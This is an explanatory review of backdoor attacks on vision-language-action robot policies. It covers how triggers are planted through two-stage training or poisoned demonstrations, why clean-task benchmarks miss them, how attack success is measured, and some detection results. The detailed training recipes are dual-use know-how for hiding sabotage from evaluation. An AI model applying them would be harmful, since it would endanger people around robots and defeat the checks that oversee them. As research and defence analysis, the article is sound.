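# Backdoors in robot policies that stay dormant on clean tasks: how they are trained, why standard evaluation misses them, and how they can be caught

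## Robot policies, hidden triggers and how both are measured

A robot policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings and any instructions into its next movements. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in the policy during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a particular mug on the table, a coloured patch in the camera image, a phrase in the instruction or a certain pose of the arm. Without the trigger, the robot works about as well as any other. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that such attacks "remain dormant under normal conditions" until a particular input or cue in the surroundings sets them off.

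The problem is fairly new because robots that learn whole behaviours are too. Industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s followed trajectories that engineers wrote out and could check by reading. Ma and colleagues trace the development from these arms to policies that map sensor readings directly to actions. The largest of these policies have billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell just by reading them what the robot will do when a red mug appears.

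### A VLA model in three parts

Most research on backdoors in robot policies now concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), which introduced objective-decoupled training (teaching the trigger and the task in separate stages), divides such a model into a perception module, a backbone and an action module. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) released OpenVLA with its weights and training code, and that openness has made it the main test subject for attacks and defences, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

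The perception module turns camera images into internal features. OpenVLA uses two image encoders, both pretrained on ordinary pictures, that process the image patch by patch. SigLIP mostly provides information about what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. A small network called the projector then converts their output into a form the language backbone accepts. The backbone is Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which takes in the image features and the words of the instruction as one sequence. OpenVLA has no separate network for the third part, because the language model itself outputs actions instead of text.

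An action is seven numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far open the gripper is. Kim and colleagues divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and reassigned the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary to those bins, so the model outputs each action as seven vocabulary entries. The robot makes the movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a good desktop graphics card. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task and can take hundreds of these steps.

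Later models differ mainly in how they output actions. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the common pattern as a vision-language backbone, usually of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with an action head. Many of these heads produce continuous numbers instead of bins. Many also predict several future movements from a single image, so the robot briefly acts without a new view of the scene.

### Learning by imitation

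A VLA model learns to move by copying. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records what the cameras showed and what the person did, and each recording is a demonstration. Training, known as behaviour cloning, then lowers this quantity:

loss = − average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l)

Here l is the instruction, oₜ is what the robot has observed up to step t, aₜ is the movement the demonstrator made, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that movement. Lowering the loss makes the demonstrator's choices more probable, but the formula doesn't account for whether a movement was sensible or safe. The policy learns to respond to each kind of image with whatever movements accompany it in the data, which explains much of the backdoor problem.

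Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 datasets from many laboratories. Users then fine-tune the model for their own robot and task, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset (10 to 150 demonstrations in the paper's experiments). Kim and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains small added matrices amounting to 1.4% of the parameters, did about as well as retraining the whole model (68.2% success against 69.7%) and took 10 to 15 hours on a single GPU. Freezing the vision encoder during fine-tuning lowered success to 47.0%. A later recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, improved both speed and success rate, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The normal way to get a capable robot policy is therefore to download somebody else's model and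 adapt it.

### LIBERO and the clean success rate

Comparing policies requires running the same tasks under the same conditions many times, and most backdoor studies do this in a simulator. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. It was designed to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, so three of its four suites vary one thing at a time.

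In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and only their location identifies the correct one. In LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up and places a different object in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes the goal. Each of these suites has ten tasks. The fourth, LIBERO-100, mixes all three kinds of variation, and Liu and colleagues split it into 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. Backdoor papers generally use only the ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, as their fourth suite.

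The simulator checks conditions on the scene, for instance that the bowl is in the drawer, and ends the rollout as a success when all of them hold, regardless of how the arm moved. Inputs, tasks and datasets that do not contain the trigger are usually called "clean", so the clean success rate is the share of rollouts without the trigger that succeed.

Sample sizes matter when comparing these rates. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports main results from 500 rollouts per suite. The main OpenVLA results in *BadVLA* differ in steps of about 1.7 percentage points, as they would if each came from 60 rollouts. In that case, 96.7% and 95.0% differ by a single rollout.

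### What makes a backdoor a backdoor

The definition of a backdoor comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test images the customer has withheld. A backdoored network passes that test because it gives wrong answers only on inputs with a property the attacker chose, called the trigger. The paper's best-known example is a classifier for US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs.

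They explained why this is possible by picturing two networks side by side, one that does the task and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot add a second network to the customer's design can still find weights that make a single network do both.

Gu and colleagues also separated targeted backdoors from untargeted ones. An untargeted backdoor in a robot policy only has to make the task fail, while a targeted one has to produce behaviour the attacker chose.

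An adversarial patch can look much like a backdoor trigger, but it targets a policy that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for an image pattern that disrupts the policy, prints it and puts it in front of the camera. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". Because a patch exploits weaknesses a model already has, its strength varies from model to model. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks from several papers in a common setup. One patch method made OpenVLA fail every time but made SpatialVLA, another open model, fail in only 39% of rollouts on average. The BadVLA backdoor, which was trained into each model, caused failure rates of 98% or more on every model tested. A backdoor trigger can also be an ordinary object, because its effect comes entirely from training.

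Backdoors are hard to tell apart from ordinary faults by watching the robot, because sound policies fail too. Kim and colleagues state that OpenVLA typically completed fewer than 90% of attempts in their own tests. But a fault that is common in use will also tend to be common in a fair test, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to include.

### From street signs to robot arms

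Two years after *BadNets*, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended backdoors to reinforcement learning, in which policies learn by trial and error from rewards. The backdoored policies were almost indistinguishable from benign ones until the trigger appeared, and defences designed for image classifiers did not work on them. *BACKDOORL* (2021) used competitive games, with a sequence of the opponent's moves as the trigger. The goal was for the backdoored agent to keep losing after the trigger had gone, which makes sense only for a system that acts over time.

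In a demonstration from *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a mobile robot slowly carries a ball on a plate towards a table. When the trigger is in the scene, the robot immediately starts spinning to the left and crashes into a wall.

In 2025, Zhou, Tie and colleagues presented what they described as the first backdoor framework designed for VLA models. By early 2026, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues listed seven training-time attacks on these models, with triggers that included image patches, phrases, physical objects and the starting position of the robot's joints.

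### Who could plant one

A paid training service has the most freedom. The customer sends a model design and data, and gets weights back. Gu and colleagues allow the service to add training examples, change the learning settings or even write the weights by hand, as long as the network keeps the architecture the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy check. *BadVLA* assumes a similar attacker, who can insert training samples, change the loss function and steer the optimisation, but cannot alter the architecture or anything that happens after delivery.

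A model's publisher controls the data, the training procedure and the weights until upload. Users who download the model usually fine-tune it on their own data, so a backdoor planted by the publisher has to survive fine-tuning to be useful to the attacker. Fu and colleagues study the case where users run the model unchanged, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.

Attackers who contribute demonstrations can alter the least. The attacker in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) has complete access to the dataset but no control over the models that others train on it. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) shows that doctored demonstrations alone can be enough to plant a backdoor in an industrial arm's policy, with the victim's training setup unchanged. The way large pools of demonstrations are assembled gives attackers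 a real opportunity. Kim and colleagues curated their data with two stated goals, consistent inputs and outputs and a balanced mix of robots, tasks and scenes. Neither would remove a well-formed demonstration that taught the wrong thing.

Whoever plants the backdoor, the trigger must still reach the robot. This normally requires access to the scene or the instruction, but *BadVLA* points out that if the trigger is a common object, someone may set it off unknowingly.

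### Attack success rates

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), and papers mean different things by it. The definition in *BadVLA* compares the suspect policy with a sound baseline:

ASR = min(1, (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀)) × 100%

C is the suspect policy's success rate on clean tasks and T is its success rate with the trigger present. C₀ and T₀ are the baseline's rates under the same conditions. The first factor is high when the trigger makes the suspect policy fail at tasks the baseline can still do with the trigger in view. The second is high when the backdoor has barely reduced success on clean tasks. On LIBERO-10, with a block of pixels as the trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA succeeded on 95.0% of clean rollouts and none of the triggered ones, while the baseline succeeded on 96.7% of both. The first factor is therefore 1, the second is 95.0/96.7, and the ASR is 98.2%.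 The cap at 1 is there because a backdoored policy sometimes beats its baseline by a rollout or two.

Multiplying the factors hides which one is responsible for a score. On LIBERO-Goal, every rollout with the pixel-block trigger failed, but a small loss on clean tasks lowered the ASR to 96.6%. On LIBERO-Object, 5% of rollouts with the mug trigger succeeded, but the ASR was still 96.4% because the policy did slightly better than its baseline on clean tasks.

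A policy that fails on every input has C = 0 and so scores 0. Zhou, Tie and colleagues ran two older poisoning methods for comparison, and both scored 0 because the training destroyed the policy. A policy that ignored the trigger completely would also score 0, so the clean success rate is needed to tell the two cases apart.

Fu and colleagues measure the share of clean success that the trigger takes away, (C − T)/C, with negative values set to zero. The formula includes no sound baseline. They use it to judge defences, where a low score is good, so a broken policy causes the opposite problem, because a defence that made the robot fail every task would score a perfect 0. They guard against this by also reporting both success rates, C and T.

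The simplest definition of attack success rate is one minus the task success rate with the trigger present, which *AttackVLA* uses for untargeted attacks. It includes failures that would have happened without the attack. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) includes the necessary control, a model trained only on clean data. By this definition, a clean OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 32.3% averaged over the four suites and 56.0% on the long tasks, while a clean OpenVLA-OFT averages 5.8%.

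The table applies all three definitions to four policies. The second row covers a different VLA model, π0.5, which Fu and colleagues tested on a physical arm. The task was to put berries in a bowl, with 30 rollouts per condition. Rows two and four assume that the trigger object does not affect a sound policy.

| Policy | Clean success | Triggered success | Sound baseline | ASR against baseline | Share of clean success lost | Plain failure rate |
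|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 95.0% | 0% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoored π0.5, physical arm | 56.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 62.9% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Policy broken on every input | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean OpenVLA, average of four suites | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 0% | 0% | 32.3% |

On the physical arm, the trigger worked almost every time, but the backdoored policy succeeded at the ordinary task in only 17 of 30 trials, compared with 26 for the clean model. That drop matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and only the definition with a baseline takes it into account.

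The success rate of a targeted backdoor is the share of triggered rollouts in which the robot carries out the behaviour the attacker chose. This is a much stricter standard than counting any task failure, since a robot can fail in many ways. Li, Zhao and colleagues' own targeted attack averaged 58.4% across three VLA models. The attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* averages 93.4% when any failure of the original task counts, and between 75.3% and 80.3% when the robot has to do what the attacker wanted.

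## Two-stage training that separates the trigger from the task

An attacker wants two things from a robot policy. It should do the task when the trigger is absent and fail when the trigger is present, and the obvious way to get both is to train for both at once. Zhou, Tie and colleagues begin *BadVLA* by writing the two goals as a single loss:

L = − average of log π(a | o, l) + λ × average of log π(a | o′, l)

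Both averages are over ordinary demonstrations. The first term is the behaviour-cloning loss, and o′ is the observation o with the trigger added. The second term has the opposite sign, so the total loss falls when the policy gives the correct movement a low probability in a scene with the trigger. The positive number λ sets the weight of the second term. The formula contains no specific wrong movement, because an attacker who only wants failure doesn't mind what the robot does instead.

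Training with both terms is difficult because o and o′ are almost the same image. They may differ in a handful of patches out of hundreds, and a well-trained policy responds to nearly identical images with nearly identical movements. The second term has to train the policy to respond completely differently to that small difference, by changing the same weights that the first term is training to do the task.

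### Gradient interference

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this conflict gradient interference and tried to measure it. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step the computer works out a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Two goals produce two gradients, and the weights follow their sum. Chen and colleagues compare the two directions with the cosine similarity:

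Sim = (g_task · g_trigger) / (‖g_task‖ × ‖g_trigger‖)

A similarity of 1 means that the gradients for the two goals point in the same direction. At 0 they are at right angles, so a small step towards one goal barely affects the other. Below 0, a step that helps one goal harms the other. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with a conventional backdoor objective, the similarity dropped early in training and then stayed around −0.4, ranging from about −0.2 to −0.5.

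The damage this does depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If they are equally long, a similarity of −0.4 still lets both goals improve, each at 60% of the speed it would reach alone. But if the task gradient is more than two and a half times as long as the trigger gradient, every combined step makes the trigger response worse. Clean examples usually far outnumber triggered ones in a poisoned dataset, so an imbalance of this size is plausible.

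An experiment in *ATAAT* fits this arithmetic. Chen and colleagues removed the component of their attack that keeps the gradients apart, then trained OpenVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks. The policy learned the tasks but not the trigger. Clean success held at 88.1%, but the robot carried out the attacker's behaviour in only 3.2% of triggered rollouts.

The attacks failed differently in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. On LIBERO-Spatial, policies trained with three existing data-poisoning attacks had clean success rates between 4.5% and 17.5%, against 91.5% for a model trained on clean data. For the two attacks they examined more closely, the error in the predicted movements was about 14 times that of the clean model, and the robot mostly stalled or jittered. They attribute this collapse to gradient interference as well, but this explanation is harder to accept because a dominant task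 gradient ought to protect the task.

Joint training does not always fail. The targeted backdoor in *AttackVLA* uses a single loss with one term for clean demonstrations and one for triggered ones. With a phrase in the instruction as the trigger, OpenVLA kept an average clean success rate of 92.4% and carried out the attacker's chosen sequence in 86.4% of triggered rollouts. With an object in the scene as the trigger, clean success was about the same, but the model carried out the attacker's sequence in only 50.4% of triggered rollouts. Joint training seems to be possible but unreliable, and harder with visual triggers.

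Objective-decoupled training avoids the conflict between trigger and task by teaching them at different times to different parts of the model.

### Stage I: moving the triggered features

The attacker starts with a working VLA model and keeps an untouched copy of it for reference. In the first stage, only the perception module changes. The backbone and the action module stay as they were. If P is the perception module in training and P₀ is the frozen original, the loss is:

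L₁ = average of ‖P(o) − P₀(o)‖² − α × average of ‖P(o′) − P(o)‖²

The first term, called the reference term, is the squared distance between the features that the old and new modules produce for the same clean image. It is zero when the features are identical, so it keeps the new module close to the old one on clean images.

The second term, called the separation term, is the squared distance between the new module's features for an image with the trigger and for the same image without it. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as that distance grows. The positive number α sets the term's weight relative to the anchor.

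The Stage I loss uses images and instructions but no demonstrated actions, so the perception module learns only to represent a scene very differently when the trigger is in it. Stage I does not specify what the robot should do in such a scene.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues checked the effect by comparing clean and triggered features before and after this stage. Before it, the cosine similarity was 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees, so the trigger barely changed the original perception module's output. Afterwards the similarity was 0.21, an angle of about 78 degrees. *BadVLA* describes triggered inputs as mapped to an "orthogonal subspace", which is a little stronger than the measurement supports. The loss doesn't require a right angle either, because it depends only on distance, and triggered features can satisfy it by moving in any direction.

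That freedom probably explains why stage I succeeds where the joint objective struggles. The two terms of L₁ still compete, because the same weights must preserve the features of one image while shifting those of a nearly identical one. But the triggered features don't have to produce any particular robot movement, and the billions of weights in the language backbone don't have to be involved. Chen and colleagues' measurement is inconclusive on this point because they used a version of the attack that they had adapted for attackers with less control over training.

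### Stage II: learning the task from clean data

In the second stage the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and the action module. The data are clean demonstrations and the loss is the ordinary one:

L₂ = − average over clean demonstrations of Σₖ log π(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, o, l)

The sum runs over the seven numbers that make up an action. OpenVLA outputs them in order, and each one depends on those before it. The trigger appears in neither the loss nor the data, so someone who inspected the stage II dataset would find only normal demonstrations of normal tasks.

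Freezing keeps the gap between clean and triggered features from closing while the rest of the model learns. Chen and colleagues note a similar practice in continual learning, where one network learns several tasks in succession. Researchers often fix the weights that matter for an old task so that a new one can't overwrite them. In a backdoored policy, the trigger response is the old task.

Freezing the vision encoder considerably reduced OpenVLA's success rate in Kim and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning, but the two-stage attack caused no comparable drop. This is probably because each OpenVLA variant in *BadVLA* had already been trained on one of the LIBERO suites, so the perception module had little left to learn about the scenes.

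### Why the robot fails without a bad example

During stage II, the backbone and the action module receive features only from clean images, so L₂ measures the policy's movements only in the region of feature space that those images occupy. Two sets of weights that produce identical movements there have the same loss, even if their movements for the displaced features differ wildly. The finished policy's response to a triggered scene is therefore a by-product of whichever weights happened to fit the clean data.

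This makes failure very likely, though not certain, because a manipulation task needs a long series of sufficiently accurate movements, and a function that was never fitted to these inputs is very unlikely to produce one. A sound policy doesn't have this problem when someone puts an unfamiliar mug on the table, because its perception module produces nearly the same features as before.

Fu and colleagues looked at what happens inside the backbone of models backdoored in this way. They estimated, for every image patch and every layer, how uncertain the model was. In clean scenes the estimate varied from place to place. In triggered scenes it was almost uniform. They explain this with a simplified model in which the trigger adds the same vector to the internal state of every patch:

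hᵢ′ = sᵢ + ρb + ξᵢ

Here sᵢ encodes what is at patch i, ξᵢ is noise, b is the direction that the backdoor adds and ρ is its strength. When ρ is large, the shared part outweighs the differences between patches that the backbone needs to locate the bowl. Fu and colleagues present this as a stylised argument that may not hold for every model, but it gives a concrete reason why the robot loses track of the whole scene when the trigger covers only a small part of it.

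Other backdoors may change a policy's internal features differently. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied policies whose backdoors came from poisoned training data. Clean and triggered images produced similar attention patterns in the early layers of the vision network, and attention shifted to the trigger only in the deeper layers. In a t-SNE plot, the triggered features formed a tight cluster beside the clean ones. Such a plot reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it can't show exactly how close the two groups are. Still, a defender shouldn't assume that every backdoor pushes triggered features as far from clean ones as stage I does.

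### Results on LIBERO

Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested OpenVLA with three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. The table gives the backdoored model's clean success rate on each LIBERO suite, with the rate for a baseline without the backdoor in brackets. The last column gives the average attack success rate (ASR), using the definition that compares the backdoored policy with that baseline.

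| Trigger | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 95.0% (96.7%) | 95.0% (98.3%) | 96.7% (98.3%) | 96.7% (95.0%) | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 96.7% (96.7%) | 95.0% (98.3%) | 100.0% (98.3%) | 95.0% (96.7%) | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 93.3% (96.7%) | 93.3% (98.3%) | 100.0% (96.7%) | 93.3% (95.0%) | 96.1% |

The largest loss of clean success is 5 points, for the stick on LIBERO-Goal. If each figure comes from 60 rollouts, the backdoored model succeeded 56 times and its baseline 59, a gap that could easily be chance. In three of the twelve comparisons, the backdoored model did slightly better than its baseline.

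With the trigger present, the backdoored model never succeeded in ten of the twelve conditions and succeeded 5% of the time in the other two. The baseline still completed at least 93.3% of its rollouts with the same triggers in view, so the mere presence of the mug or the stick doesn't explain the failures. The poisoning methods that Zhou, Tie and colleagues ran for comparison ruined the policy's performance on clean tasks as well.

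The effect didn't depend on where in the image the trigger appeared, and it weakened only moderately when the trigger was small. Compressing the images or adding noise did little to stop it. In the same paper's tests, the backdoor also largely survived further fine-tuning on other LIBERO suites.

Sixty rollouts are too few to distinguish a small drop in clean-task success from no drop. Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA with 500 rollouts per condition. Clean success was between 94.0% and 98.6% on the four suites, and all 2,000 triggered rollouts failed. They give no sound OpenVLA baseline for comparison, so the experiment is better evidence that the trigger works than that the backdoor leaves clean-task performance intact.

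The paper does give a baseline for π0.5, a VLA model that produces continuous movements instead of choosing from bins, and there the attack was less well hidden. On the ten long tasks, clean success fell from 88.4% to 79.8%, a drop too large to attribute to chance at this sample size. It fell from 95.8% to 91.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and changed by 2.4 points or less on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. The trigger worked almost perfectly, cutting task success to 0.6% or less on all four suites.

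The physical-arm tests in the same paper support the same conclusion. In the berry task, the backdoored policy's clean success rate was more than a third lower than the sound policy's. In a second task, which involved putting one block on a plate and stacking another on top, the sound policy succeeded in 30 of 30 rollouts and the backdoored one in 28. With the trigger, a purple block, present, the backdoored policy succeeded in only 1. The attack's effect on clean-task success apparently varies a good deal between tasks and models, and OpenVLA on LIBERO is one of the more favorable cases for the attacker.

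### A second model and a second simulator

Zhou, Tie and colleagues also attacked SpatialVLA, an open model that adds information about three-dimensional position to the image features. They tested it on three tasks with a Google robot in SimplerEnv, a simulator that supports several robot platforms.

In two of the tasks, picking up an object and moving one object near another, the baseline and the backdoored model both succeeded in 70% of clean rollouts. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's success fell to zero, giving an ASR of 100%. In the third task, picking up a drinks can, the backdoored model succeeded in 70% of clean rollouts and the baseline in 80%. The backdoored model again failed every triggered rollout, but its lower clean success reduced the ASR to 87.5%.

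Every success rate in this experiment is a multiple of ten, so each may be based on as few as ten rollouts. A difference between 80% and 70% would then be one rollout. The results show that the method isn't specific to OpenVLA's design, but they provide very little evidence of how well the backdoor hides.

*AttackVLA* found failure rates of 98% or more for this backdoor on three VLA models, but these rates include failures that would have happened anyway. This matters most for SpatialVLA on the ten long tasks. The model's clean success rates there were only 14% to 23% in the paper's own backdoor experiments, so a 100% failure rate with the trigger is much less impressive than it sounds.

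### What each part contributes

Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested which parts of the training matter by removing them one at a time and rerunning OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites.

Without the separation term, the trigger did almost nothing, with an average ASR of 1.2%, and the policy still succeeded in 92.1% of clean rollouts. This is the clearest evidence for the explanation of failure given above. Stage II was the same as before and its training data also contained no triggers, yet the policy still worked in triggered scenes because their features had not moved. Training on clean data makes a policy fragile only if those features have already been displaced.

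Without the reference term, average clean success fell to 74.2%. Success on LIBERO-Object dropped by 5 points, but on the ten long tasks it fell from 95.0% to 38.3%. The average ASR also fell, to 76.5%, which could make the trigger seem weaker.

The trigger worked as well as ever. On each suite, the ASR equals the backdoored model's clean success rate divided by the baseline's, which can only happen if every triggered rollout failed. For the long tasks, 38.3/95.0 gives 40.3%, exactly the reported ASR. So the whole decline in the score came from lost competence on clean tasks. The reference term therefore hides the backdoor but contributes nothing to making the trigger work.

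Without stage II, clean success and ASR were both 0.0% on all four suites. This is a little surprising, because the reference term is supposed to keep clean features where they were, and if it did so perfectly, the untouched backbone should have kept working. Evidently stage I shifts the clean features enough to break the policy. The backbone and the action module then have to relearn the task from the altered features, which is possible because the reference term keeps them close enough to the originals. Alternatively, the starting model may not yet have mastered the LIBERO tasks and needed stage II to learn them, but this is less likely because the OpenVLA variants are described as already trained on the suites.

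With all components in place, clean success averaged 95.9% and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 98.8%. The ASR is half a point higher than in the main results for the same trigger only because the baseline on the long tasks is 95.0% here, compared with 96.7% in the main results.

### What a triggered rollout looks like

After the trigger comes into view, the robot drifts off course gradually. Zhou, Tie and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's hand in clean and triggered rollouts of the same task, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. Clean paths were smooth and fairly direct. Triggered paths started out normally, then bent away from the target and made detours, and errors accumulated until the hand missed the object. Zhou and colleagues regard this drift as something that helps make the attack stealthy, since no single moment looks like a malfunction.

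This fits the mechanism. The policy has learned no alternative behaviour to switch to. Each movement changes the hand's position and rotation only slightly, so after a wrong one the camera shows a scene slightly further from anything in the demonstrations, and the next movement starts from there.

Individual movements can still look abnormal when the path drifts. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) compares the movements that backdoored policies predict for clean and triggered inputs. An isolation forest, an algorithm that flags data points which are easy to separate from the rest, flagged 98% of the BadVLA model's triggered predictions on a sorting task and 99% on a pick-and-place task. On the sorting task, the average distance between triggered and clean predictions was 18.8 in the paper's normalised units. For TabVLA, a backdoor that makes the gripper open, the corresponding figures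 were 13% and 1.1.

The two findings are compatible. The position of the hand is the sum of all its movements so far, so a series of abnormal movements takes some time to produce an obviously wrong path. A program that examines the movements themselves may not have to wait, because they can be highly abnormal from the start even when a person watching sees only slow drift.

Trigger-induced failures may also be more violent than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues scored rollouts by adding up penalties for overloaded joints, excessive hand speed and collisions. The total averaged 15.2 when a policy failed at an ordinary task without any attack, and 150.7 for trigger-induced failures of their BadVLA comparison model.

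### What the attacker gives up

The two-stage method produces an untargeted backdoor because the backbone and the action module never learn what to do with displaced features. The attacker therefore can't choose what the robot will do. It might drop the object, miss it or knock something over. *BadVLA* lists this among its limitations and leaves open whether targeted backdoors would work on VLA models at all. *AttackVLA* has since shown that they can, but its attack trains the model on triggered demonstrations of the attacker's chosen movements.

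The method also requires more control over training than someone who only contributes demonstrations has. A training service or a model's publisher has enough control.

Chen and colleagues tried to adapt the attack for attackers with less access. When the attacker could only alter the data, the policy's clean success on two LIBERO suites was 16.1% and 17.5%, and the attacker's chosen behaviour appeared in about 13% of triggered rollouts. When the attacker could also fine-tune the model, clean success was about 51% and the chosen behaviour appeared in 38% to 39% of triggered rollouts. Judging the original attack by how often the chosen behaviour appeared is somewhat unfair, because it was never meant to produce one. The loss of clean success is a fair objection, because even a careless customer would reject a policy that fails about half or more of its ordinary tasks.

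The trigger has to be visible to the camera. Stage I creates the gap by changing how the model processes images, so the published method cannot hide a trigger in the wording of an instruction.

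## Backdoors planted through the training data

Someone who only supplies demonstrations can't use the two-stage method, because it requires control over training. But if altered demonstrations were enough to plant a dormant backdoor, an attacker wouldn't need separate stages.

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that poisoning the training data is enough to plant a backdoor in a VLA model. They argue that a robot task can run for hundreds of steps, which dilutes small changes. They also argue that images, words and movements are too entangled in the model for an attacker to steer it through one of them, and that it is hard to make poisoned data that works in many situations.

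They also tested two simpler methods on OpenVLA. In the first, they added a fixed visual trigger to some training images, paired each with a random seven-number action, and mixed them with clean data for ordinary training. In the second, they also changed the loss. Clean images kept the usual loss, while the loss for triggered images pushed each of the seven numbers towards the end of its range further from the correct value.

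Both methods left the policy with 0% clean success on all four LIBERO suites with all three triggers. In its discussion, *BadVLA* describes these methods as either ruining the policy or leaving it insensitive to the trigger, but its results show only the first outcome. Because the policy failed even on clean tasks, the results can't show whether it learned the trigger.

Random labels are an unusually harsh form of poisoning because nothing in the input predicts them. In an ordinary demonstration, the movement is largely predictable from the image and the instruction, so training can bring the loss on that example close to zero. If random labels are spread evenly over OpenVLA's 256 bins, the best possible response to a triggered scene is to give every bin the same probability, which leaves the average loss at ln 256, about 5.5, for each of the seven numbers. The poisoned examples keep pushing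 the weights in arbitrary directions throughout training, and the same weights must handle clean images that look almost identical. This probably explains much of the collapse, though Zhou, Tie and colleagues didn't test it.

### Redirecting the robot to another object

A few months later, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the random labels with real demonstrations in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. They added a box with a toxic-material label to the scene and had people steer the simulated LIBERO arm by hand, as the benchmark's creators had done. The instruction still described the ordinary task, but the person picked up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the table. These demonstrations made up a tenth of the training data. The attack, called GoBA, doesn't require access to the model or control over its training.

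The poisoned policies did their ordinary tasks as well as unpoisoned ones. Averaged over the four suites, the success rate on clean tasks was 94.9% for the poisoned π0, a VLA model that produces continuous movements, and 94.2% for its unpoisoned baseline. For OpenVLA, the rates were 79.6% and 76.5%. With the box in view, the poisoned policies failed the original task in at least 97.5% of rollouts on every suite.

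π0 completed the attacker's task, putting the box in the right place, in 97.0% of triggered rollouts, while OpenVLA did so in only 58.4%. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues sorted the triggered rollouts by whether the robot touched nothing, tried to move the box and failed, or succeeded. OpenVLA tried and failed in about 37%, so it went for the box in roughly 95% and fell short mostly because it handled the box poorly. A test with a knife as the trigger object supports this. The people recording demonstrations had found the knife the hardest object to grasp, and OpenVLA completed the attacker's task with it in only 25.6% of rollouts but tried and failed in another 59.0%.

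*BadVLA* obscures this distinction by counting any failure of the original task toward the attack success rate (ASR), which is why GoBA scores 99.6% on OpenVLA by that measure.

Other tests suggest that the policy had learned to fetch a particular object. With a packet of cookies as the trigger, attention in OpenVLA's first layer shifted from the soup can named in the instruction to the packet. With three packets in the scene, completion of the attacker's task fell from 62.3% to 27.2%, though the original task still failed in 95.5% of rollouts. In replays with two packets, the arm sometimes swung between them. With three, it sometimes picked up the correct one and then stopped.

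The attack needed very few altered demonstrations. With one per task, alongside about 50 clean ones, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 66.5% of triggered rollouts. When only half the tasks contained an altered demonstration, the trigger worked only in that half, and the average fell to 22.9%.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the altered demonstrations before training. They compared the positions where the robot's hand ended up, using either a distance threshold or a clustering algorithm. Both methods perfectly separated altered from clean demonstrations when the altered ones ended somewhere unusual. But when the robot put the wrong object in the usual basket, the filter missed every altered demonstration. (The paper's reported accuracy of 82.5% for this case matches its two error rates only if their labels are swapped.) The attack worked nearly as well in this form,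 with 60.1% completion against 62.3%, so checking where demonstrations end is useful as a first filter but doesn't reliably catch the attack.

### Dropping the object

An attacker can also change much less than a whole demonstration. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing LIBERO demonstrations and recorded no new movements. They added a small mark to the camera images and changed the gripper's label from closed to open while the robot was holding something. After training, the robot worked normally until the mark appeared, then let go. *AttackVLA* tests this attack under the name TabVLA, which an earlier version of *DropVLA* used.

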